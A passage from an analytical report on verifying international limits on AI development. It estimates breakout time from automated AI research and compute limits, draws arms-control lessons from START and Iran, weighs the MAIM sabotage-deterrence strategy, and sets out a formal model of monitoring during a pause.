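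Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues, estimate values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from past progress in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. This estimate covers gains from software alone, with compute held fixed. It assumes that AI can already do all of the research and that only diminishing returns slow progress, and it rests on thin data about r.

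Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a standard equation for this process, which also gives some idea of how much a limit on chips might help:

Rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

A is the efficiency of the AI researchers, measured as the research they do per unit of compute. C is the compute that runs them, and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers usually achieve less than twice as much. β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Efficiency grows faster than exponentially if λ is larger than β, because the exponent on A is then above 1.

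Under this equation, cutting C to a tenth makes every stage take 10^λ times as long. If λ is 0.5, that is about 3.2 times as long, and the year and a half before the pace rises tenfold becomes nearly five years. If λ is 1, it becomes fifteen years. Cutting compute doesn't change the exponent on A, so in this model a chip limit delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. Freezing compute at its current level would prevent the speedup from further growth in compute, but would not slow research below its present pace.

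Ord objects that such equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, each AI system helps a developer build a better one, and each round takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite within a finite period, as the equation implies it would.

Training time helps determine the minimum breakout time. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so a violator four generations from a decisive capability would need at least a year if each generation required a run of that length. A limit on chips would lengthen every run. But breakout could be faster if the developer improved the same model repeatedly without a full new run, or if one generation brought a larger gain than the one before it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and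 Halstead (2026) added training time to the AI Futures Project's model in August and found that it made very fast progress less likely.

Most current forecasts assume that compute keeps growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of improvement in methods rises only with the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers must be working something like 4 to 9 times as fast. The lower figure allows for uncertainty about AI's share. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because the easy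 ideas are also being used up faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

Cotra writes that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project similarly forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

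These forecasts have changed quickly. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance that progress by November would be as fast as METR's report implied. A treaty with limits based on the August forecast would have needed revision within three months.

### The case for bottlenecks

Cunningham and colleagues explain that an input to research becomes a bottleneck when other inputs can't replace it. They list human labour, data and compute (for experiments, training and running AI systems) as possible bottlenecks. If every promising idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers with too few chips will spend most of their time waiting for compute.

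Chan and colleagues accept that the evidence on experiments is mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce runaway progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments might not show what works at a larger scale. But researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, and they may get better at it.

Davidson (2026), one of Chan's co-authors, applies METR's report to this dispute in *Updates from METR report*. He reasons that labour had accelerated while the growth of compute had not, and progress had still roughly doubled. This rules out the strictest view, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. A bottleneck could still appear later, when labour has grown much more. Some methods may also work only at large scale, in which case freezing compute would stop researchers from discovering them.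 Davidson concludes that accelerating progress with fixed compute "could go either way". Even without such acceleration, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

The doubling itself is somewhat uncertain. METR's main measurement, a benchmark index for Anthropic's models, gives a speed-up of 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would have exaggerated the later improvement. If the true figure is nearer 1.4, Davidson's argument against a strict compute bottleneck is weaker.

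People could also remain the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that lets each chip do more research from progress that lets AI take over tasks that only humans could do. In its model, the tasks depend on one another, so speeding up some of them helps less and less if others still require a person. Efficiency gains alone would eventually stop speeding up research. The model leaves out experiments, which could slow research further.

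Data may matter more in some fields than in others. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Chan and colleagues think AI research also suits this method, while fields such as biology may require slow and expensive real-world experiments. Breakout time would therefore be shorter if a treaty's endpoint were AI that automates AI research than if it were AI that produces new biological technology.

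A chip limit adds the most breakout time if compute is the main bottleneck, because each chip withheld then directly slows research. If automated researchers can work around a shortage of chips, the same limit adds less time, and a treaty has to rely more on restrictions on research. Negotiators would need to know which of these is true before they could estimate how many months a given chip limit would add.

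### What the latest measurements show

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model itself may finish them in minutes. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

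At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, but nobody knows what horizon corresponds to a decisive capability. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues call this a huge weakness of forecasts that rely on time horizons. They can't say at what horizon a company would no longer need human programmers, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. The tasks are also mostly software tasks whose answers METR can check. And the trend comes from companies that add chips every month, so it is weak evidence of how fast a party could advance under a treaty that limited its chips.

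Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take four months to match the scores of the best closed models.

The lag between a leading developer and its followers is useful for estimating where a violator could start. But it measures the time needed to reach a level that someone else has already reached, and a breakout would go on to a level that the treaty is supposed to keep everyone from reaching. Followers can also read about the leader's methods and train on the output of its models, and a treaty might remove that help. In Gan's model of a pause, the follower slows down once it can no longer borrow ideas. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, but they said it was unclear how long anyone would need to get from there to superintelligence.

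AI's share of laboratory research is a more direct measure of the process that could shorten breakout time. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people.

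The speed-up from AI isn't proportional to the share of the work it does. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74 percent as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is higher, partly because AI also helps people with the tasks they still do. On the same simple assumption, research would be 10 times as fast if AI did 90 percent of the work and 100 times as fast if it did 99 percent. Most of the speed-up would therefore come as AI took over the last few tasks, which may be the hardest to automate.

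## From detection to effective action

Breakout time sets a deadline for the other parties' response. Before it runs out, someone has to notice a sign of a violation, governments have to agree that a violation has occurred and decide what to do, and their action has to take effect. D ends when governments accept the evidence, and A runs from then until their action takes effect.

### Iklé's question

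In January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, published an article in Foreign Affairs called "After Detection—What?". The arms control debate then was mostly about how to detect violations, above all of a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Iklé argued that detection was not enough, because a government may cheat even if it expects to be caught, provided it thinks it can discourage, get around or absorb the reaction of others (Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*).

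*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study (Iklé, 1960), considers what a violator might have to fear: world opinion could turn against it, and the injured country could respond politically or militarily. Military measures could either restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement or go beyond it. Iklé expected little of world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also thought they would be hard to sustain, since the injured country might not want to jeopardize its other long-term policies over a violation that had already succeeded.

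He also doubted that merely restoring the old situation would deter anyone, and a little algebra shows why. Let G be what a violator gains if it gets away with cheating, and p the probability that the others both detect the violation and respond. If the response only restores the old situation, a violator that fails loses nothing. Its expected gain is (1 − p) × G, which is positive unless p is exactly 1. Iklé put the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter, the response has to impose a further loss, L, large enough that

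p × L > (1 − p) × G

If inspectors detect 90 percent of violations and governments always respond, L only needs to exceed one ninth of G. If governments respond to just 30 percent of detected violations, p falls to 0.27 and L has to be more than 2.7 times G. Perfect detection would help little, because p would rise only to 0.3 and L would still have to be more than 2.3 times G.

The loss Iklé had in mind was a renewed arms race, in which the injured country would abandon restraint and build up its forces, accepting higher military spending and the risk of fiercer competition. This threat works only if the injured country can still compete after the violation has succeeded. Once a violator has a decisive AI capability, nobody may be able to punish it, so even a severe response may be worthless if it takes effect after B. If AI instead brings military advantages one at a time, the threat of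 an arms race remains more effective.

Roberts reviewed the argument forty years later and found that governments had gained many more ways to respond. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, several treaties had their own bodies to investigate complaints, and the UN Security Council had become the last resort. But in a treaty with many members, a violation may not threaten most of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. An AI treaty might have less of this problem if its members believed that superintelligence endangers everyone wherever it is built. Governments that saw only a contest between the United States and China might prefer to stay out.

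Disputes over evidence also cause delay. Iklé wanted proof that the public would find authoritative and impartial. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but many US allies were unconvinced. Roberts adds that some governments presumably find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

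Even good evidence of a violation can take years to produce a result. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines four cases, including a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where its 1972 missile defence treaty with the United States did not allow one. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. Deep Cuts' *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes".

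### How the United States assessed START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), written for Congress while the talks continued, describes a process with three main parts: monitoring Soviet forces, judging whether they comply, and deciding how to respond to suspected or confirmed violations. Most people in Washington accepted the usual American test, which was whether militarily significant violations would be detected early enough to respond, but they agreed less on which violations would count as militarily significant.

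That disagreement was still unsettled when the Senate voted. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the START Treaty* (1992) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not say how many hidden missiles would matter, only that Russia had little military incentive to cheat. The committee would have preferred the Chiefs to specify which types and levels of cheating mattered before intelligence analysts described how Russia might cheat. If governments wait until after a violation to set the threshold, they have to argue about it while B is running out.

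American confidence varied greatly with the thing to be monitored, and each case has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Object of monitoring under START | American confidence in 1992 | Rough counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos and on submarines, and heavy bombers | Virtual certainty about the number | Large data centres |
| Warheads actually on a given missile | Unreliable without inspectors on site | What the chips in a known data centre are computing |
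| Mobile missiles in storage | Questionable | Chips outside known data centres |

The Director of Central Intelligence could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for stored missiles. He could only set an upper bound, judging that the Soviet Union had no large programme to hide several hundred or more. This uncertainty was tolerable because the Joint Chiefs thought the cheating schemes that analysts considered feasible would have had little military effect. A few hundred extra missiles might have mattered more to a weaker country. An AI treaty could tolerate a similar margin of hidden chips only if they were too few to produce a decisive capability.

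The United States also traded away some monitoring. Its negotiators had wanted permanent inspectors at the gates of Soviet factories that made solid rocket motors, which would have made it much harder to build mobile missiles in secret. They dropped the demand in return for concessions on two American bombers. The committee was confident in the treaty as a whole largely because the Soviet Union had collapsed. It wrote that the same gaps would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had remained strong and hostile. Negotiators on AI could not count on a similar change in their rival.

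START also left lawful ways to prepare a breakout. Both sides could store extra missiles and deploy some missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested lawful safeguards against this, such as continuing weapons research, keeping factories ready, and deploying mobile missiles that could survive a first strike. These safeguards shorten A or make the violation less useful, but they don't improve detection.

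The State Department used the same reasoning about New START, the successor treaty. According to a department report described in The Washington Times (2010), Russian cheating would have little if any effect on the American ability to retaliate, because the United States could quickly load more warheads onto bombers and missiles it already had. Such a response only has to prevent the violator from gaining anything, even if it doesn't stop the violation. That is much easier when each side already has enough weapons to destroy the other.

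### How long the response to Iran took

Iran shows how long the whole sequence can take when a violator denies wrongdoing and the other governments disagree.

| Event | Date | Time since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| An Iranian opposition group reveals secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak | August 2002 | None |
| The IAEA's board finds Iran in non-compliance | September 2005 | 3 years 1 month |
| The board refers Iran to the Security Council | February 2006 | 3 years 6 months |
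| The Security Council imposes its first sanctions | December 2006 | 4 years 4 months |
| Iran and six powers conclude the nuclear deal | July 2015 | 12 years 11 months |
| Israel and the United States attack | June 2025 | 22 years 10 months |
| The United States and Israel begin a second, longer campaign | About the start of March 2026 | About 23 years 7 months |

Negotiations, more than poor evidence, delayed the formal finding of Iran's non-compliance. Inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003, and by that November the IAEA had reported years of undeclared nuclear work. But Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate, and governments held back the finding while the talks went on. In October 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment. The suspension slowed Iran down for over two years, so part of the delay was spent on a response that worked for a while.

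The steps after the finding were also slow. The board took more than four months to refer the case to the Security Council, and the Council then took more than ten months to impose sanctions. The first sanctions mainly covered nuclear and missile goods. Much heavier ones on banking and oil followed between 2010 and 2012. Meanwhile, Iran went from having no working enrichment plant to about 19,000 installed centrifuges.

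The delay did not lead to an Iranian bomb, because Iran advanced slowly and apparently never decided to complete one. A violator working at full speed would have had far more time than it needed. In the example of automated research in which breakout takes just over two months, the violator would finish in less time than the IAEA's board took to refer Iran's case to the Security Council.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shortened one part of the response. If a party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted otherwise, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. But Iran had begun exceeding the deal's limits in mid-2019, so almost all of the delay was in deciding to use the procedure.

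### What the attacks on Iran achieved

Military action was much faster once governments had decided on it. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025 and the United States soon joined. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that in 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known operating enrichment plants. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, a judgment that the IAEA's inspectors had not endorsed. The agency said that it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

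The strikes reduced Iran's enrichment capacity but apparently left most of its enriched uranium intact. The IAEA estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), experts believe the stock survived. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 at Fordo and the rest at Natanz. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the material at Isfahan.

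The survival of the stock matters because a plant that needs 12 months to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium needs only 4 to 11 days from uranium enriched to 60 percent. If an attack destroyed 95 percent of such a plant's centrifuges, the remaining 5 percent would need about 20 years to make the same amount from natural uranium. They would need only about three to seven months if the 60 percent stock survived and the owner could get to it.

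The attacks also made detection much harder. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA, which planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day and the inspection never took place. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. According to the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026), in June 2026 the agency had no information on the uranium stock and described itself as "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities".

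So the attacks probably lengthened B, by destroying centrifuges, and certainly made D longer and less predictable. Nobody outside Iran can say which change was larger. In August 2026, more than five months into the second campaign, officials and experts told Ynet's sources that the strikes had slowed the programme considerably without ending it. In October, Vice President JD Vance told Reuters that Iran had to make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity before the war could end, which is the kind of limit the United States had obtained by negotiation in 2015.

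An attack on an AI project might do more lasting damage in one respect, because the violator might not be able to replace its expensive chips. But the violator could keep a copy of its best model elsewhere, much as Iran apparently kept its uranium, and its researchers would still know what they had learned. Rebuilding would then take as long as getting new chips.

### What inspectors could monitor in AI

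No treaty body monitors AI development yet, so estimates of D for AI come from proposals. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that others can check. It discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treats them as complementary. Some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and Shih and colleagues think practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and companies.

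The easiest things to monitor are the supply of new chips and large data centres, which use a lot of power and stay in one place. Training runs are harder to check, because inspectors can know that a building contains 100,000 chips without knowing what those chips are computing. To find out, they need access to the site or its records, but the owner will want to protect its commercial and military secrets.

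The cost of inspection depends heavily on the number of sites. For START, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that preparing a few tens of sites for inspection, mostly to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, might cost a few hundred million dollars. If the United States had to prepare many hundreds, the cost could reach tens of billions. Inspecting missile sites under an earlier treaty cost only about $40 million a year. These figures are in 1990 prices, and data centres differ from missile factories, but they suggest that inspection would cost less under proposals such as MIRI's, which would move most chips into a limited number of monitored facilities.

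Small sites and algorithmic research are the hardest to monitor. A research group may need few chips to develop a better training method, and its work can look much like lawful research. Roberts describes a similar difficulty with biological weapons, where treaties permit defensive work but ban offensive work, and the line between them is unclear. Inspectors under START had less of this problem because they could agree on what a missile was.

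Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal to slow AI development, gives one of the few numerical estimates of how well governments could track chips. It estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent of AI chips. It also estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal and the United States carried out the plan competently.

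The number of chips in a secret project matters more than its share of the total. The group's median estimate at one point was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the project would pass MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than half an hour. It could do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2 days, 10^27 in 19 days, and 10^28 in a little over 6 months. The experiments needed beforehand could take much longer. Running so many chips also gives the other parties more chances to detect the project, and the estimate of 1.5 million doesn't account for detection.

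Plan A worsens this problem in one way, because it lets the world's compute grow while restricting research. If the total grows from a million chips to 100 million, one percent of it grows from 10,000 chips to a million. The AI Futures Project defends this choice by arguing that new algorithms can leak to a secret project, whereas chips cannot. A sceptic can answer that a project with so many chips might rediscover the restricted methods itself. Davidson separately objects that a large stock of chips could quickly go back to forbidden research if the deal broke down. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the estimates remain very uncertain.

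The estimate of diverted compute also depends on how much proof governments require. It is the amount China could divert without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence. American officials might have strong suspicions well before China diverted that much, but they might not be able to act on them.

Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance in any year that a rival is secretly breaking out. Monitoring raises an alarm in 90 percent of the years when the rival is breaking out, and in 10 percent of the years when it isn't. Only about a third of the alarms are then real. If governments wait for a second, independent alarm of the same quality, about four fifths of the cases they act on are real. But they miss 19 percent of breakouts instead of 10 percent, and a treaty with a short breakout time may not leave them time to wait for the second alarm.

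### The choice of responses

Once governments accept that a party is breaking out, they could resume their own AI development, impose sanctions, cut off the supply of chips, or use sabotage or force. The speeds below are rough inferences from the Iranian case and from how each measure works.

| Response | When it could take effect | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Work could restart within days or weeks if chips and staff are ready, but restoring a lead could take months | It renews the race toward the prohibited capability |
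| Sanctions | Months to agree, often years to change policy | The violator finishes first |
| Cutting off chips | New deliveries could stop within weeks, but installed chips keep running | It harms lawful users and encourages the violator to make its own chips |
| Sabotage or attack | Hours to weeks once governments have prepared and decided | War, possibly between nuclear powers, and the loss of inspections |

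Iklé would have called resuming development a restorative measure. He pointed out that such measures leave a party caught cheating roughly where it would have been without a treaty. Resuming development can still protect the injured party if that party has kept its chips and staff ready, as the United States kept spare room for warheads on its missiles.

Sanctions suit violators that are far from breakout and have much to lose. Roberts notes that sanctions became more effective over four decades as governments began acting together rather than alone and learned to target particular companies. But they still aren't fast, and the first sanctions on Iran didn't stop its uranium enrichment.

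A ban on chip exports can be imposed quickly because the main suppliers' home governments can order them to stop. Its effect depends on how many chips the violator already has. It would seriously hinder a party that needs five times its present number for the final training run. If the party already has enough, the ban would change little before the run ended, although failed chips would become harder to replace.

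As breakout time gets shorter, slower measures no longer have time to work. With a year, governments could try diplomacy and an export ban, and still have time for stronger action if these failed. With two months, only sabotage or attack would be likely to stop the violator. A treaty with a short breakout time therefore increases the chance that governments will have to decide whether to go to war while they still disagree about the evidence.

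### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published a strategy that makes sabotage the main safeguard and doesn't depend on a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

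AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind MAIM. The first state to control superintelligence would probably dominate the others, so rival states watch each other's progress closely. A state that sees a rival getting close would disable the rival's project before it could succeed, by cyberattack or if necessary with missiles. Because every state expects this, none makes an open bid for dominance. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to prevent a rival from gaining the capability at all. Like a treaty, it therefore needs D + A to be shorter than B.

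AI Frontiers objects that states can't observe each other's progress well enough. Chips, computing capacity and data centres are the most visible signs, but they may be poor guides to capability. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developer had spent much less on it than American companies spent on comparable models. Progress could also come in bursts too fast for spies to report and governments to act on. The work is harder to follow because it is spread across many laboratories and sites, including those of at least a dozen companies in the United States.

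Monitoring a rival closely can itself be dangerous. Spies who learn how near the rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival has reason to treat monitoring as theft. Each side also has a motive to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, and because the other side knows this, it has less reason to believe reassuring evidence.

A state may therefore miss a real breakout or attack a harmless project, for example because it thinks chips bought for an ordinary cloud service are meant for building superintelligence. AI Frontiers argues that fear of missing a breakout makes a mistaken attack more likely. If each side expects to be attacked once it looks close to success, each has a reason to attack first.

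Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of this objection. They want states to develop ways of telling dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks data centres that only serve consumers. They propose that spies follow leading scientists' work as well as the chips, and they think a large AI project is relatively easy to spy on and sabotage. If development later needs fewer chips or fewer large sites, they expect AI systems to help with verification. They also propose keeping data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and having rivals discuss how a conflict might escalate.

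AI Frontiers accepts that these measures would help but doubts that they would be accurate or fast enough, since verification by AI does not exist yet and may arrive only after the dangerous thresholds have passed. On present evidence this is a fair criticism of MAIM as a guarantee, but deterrence doesn't need perfect observation. A state may hold back if it thinks a rival has even a moderate chance of finding and stopping its project, provided that failure would be damaging enough. Imperfect observation does, however, make an attack by mistake more likely.

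Events in Iran support both sides. Two governments attacked a programme that they thought was getting too close to a prohibited capability, so the threat of preventive attack is credible. But their evidence was disputed, which is the concern AI Frontiers raises, and years of threats had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium to 60 percent. Unlike Iran, the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which makes each more reluctant to strike the other's data centres and makes a mistaken strike far more dangerous.

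AI Frontiers recommends that states monitor other inputs besides chips, such as new algorithms, talent and energy, and that they set clear thresholds for action. The Senate committee wanted something similar from the Joint Chiefs in 1992. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand would leave governments less to argue about once signs of a breakout appeared, though it wouldn't make those signs appear any sooner.

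## A model of how the response window shrinks during a pause

If two countries pause AI development and both comply, the gap between their best models stays the same, but breakout time can still fall because chip factories keep running and data centres keep growing. A country that starts cheating in the second year of a pause has more computing power than it had on the first day, so it needs less time to succeed. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this effect to work out how long two rivals could sustain a pause.

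In the model's main example, the leader is six months ahead of the follower, and both agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader (diffusion). Breakout time is how long the follower needs to catch up, and the response window is that time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme.

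### Why a six-month lead takes a year to close

Let G be the capability gap, a the amount that the follower's own research closes each month, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. While the leader stands still, the gap shrinks at a monthly rate of

a + δG

Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

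G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Before the pause, a follower that keeps pace with the leader moves at a + δG₀ a month, so its lag in months is G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

T* ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

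This is always more than 1, and it grows with u. The more a follower depends on the leader's ideas, the longer it takes to close the gap once the leader stops producing new ones.

Gan takes his inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a lag of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2. This requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress, and δ is about 13 percent a month. If the initial gap is 100 units, the follower advances as follows.

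| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

At its initial speed, the follower would have closed the gap in six months. Instead it covers 69 units in that time and needs another six months for the last 31.

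Gan assumes the 12 months and works backwards to the share of the follower's initial progress that must come from diffusion. That share would be 94 percent if the lag were 4 months and 58 percent if it were 8 months. Nobody has measured it directly.

Slowing diffusion would give the leader more time. In Gan's full model, halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. By the simple formula, doubling the diffusion rate would cut the catch-up time to about 8 months. The AI Futures Project recommends making AI research public during a pause, partly because this makes verification easier, but it would also speed diffusion and so shorten the catch-up time.

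A leader could also slow down without stopping. It would keep its lead indefinitely if it moved at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the full model runs at 13 percent of the leader's normal pace at the same capability. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader could match that pace with 1.7 percent of its usual research compute, or just under 1 percent of its total compute. But at that pace the gap would shrink towards zero, leaving almost no time to respond to anything unexpected.

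### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays the same

The simple formula treats the follower's research speed as constant. Gan's full model lets it rise as the follower gains compute and better models. He assumes compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, so it quadruples in a year. Because of the square-root rule, a secret programme that starts after one year begins with twice the research speed it would have had on the first day. One that starts after two years begins with 16 times the compute and four times the speed.

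| Month in which cheating starts | Compute, compared with month 0 | Speed of own research, compared with month 0 | Catch-up time, full model | Catch-up time, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 10.25 months | 10.0 months |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 8.61 months | 8.2 months |
| 18 | 8 | 2.8 | 7.10 months | 6.5 months |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 5.74 months | 5.1 months |

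The last column shows the simple formula recalculated with the faster research speed at each date. The values fall in much the same way, which suggests that growth in compute before the cheating starts explains most of the decline.

An inspector who compared the two countries' best models would see no change during these months. Yet a detection system that takes ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause and too slow a year later, even if the leader could restart instantly. Gan therefore suggests that a long agreement should require faster detection over time or schedule an earlier restart.

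A scheduled restart limits the leader's exposure because the leader resumes work on that date whether or not it has discovered a violation. The follower succeeds only if the catch-up time is shorter than both the remaining pause and the time the leader needs to detect the violation and respond. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, a secret programme no longer has time to catch up once the pause reaches month 31.8, with 4.2 months remaining.

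### How much monitoring an agreement needs

The condition D + A < B gives each violation a single detection time. In practice inspectors might find it early, late or not at all. Gan describes monitoring by its intensity, m, the average number of findings a month that it would produce if a country were cheating. If the response window is w months, the chance of finding a secret programme in time is

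1 − e^(−mw)

Whether that chance is enough depends on what each country stands to gain or lose. Gan assigns a value of 1 to a country's survival and 4 to complete strategic control. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

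| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond (V) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A cheat that the inspectors catch in time ends up in a race, worth R. Otherwise it gets V. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

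C ≥ e^(−mw) × V + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

Solving for m gives the minimum monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(V − R) ÷ (C − R)]

Gan calls ξ the breakout temptation. With the values above, ξ is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. The required monitoring is inversely proportional to the window, so it doubles when the window halves.

The countries also have to think the monitoring is worth its price. Each pays η for every unit of m, and it will join only if cooperation minus this cost is at least as good as racing:

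m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible only while the minimum that deters is below the maximum that both will pay for:

w ≥ ξ × η ÷ (C − R) = 0.383 × 27 ÷ 1.5 = 6.89 months

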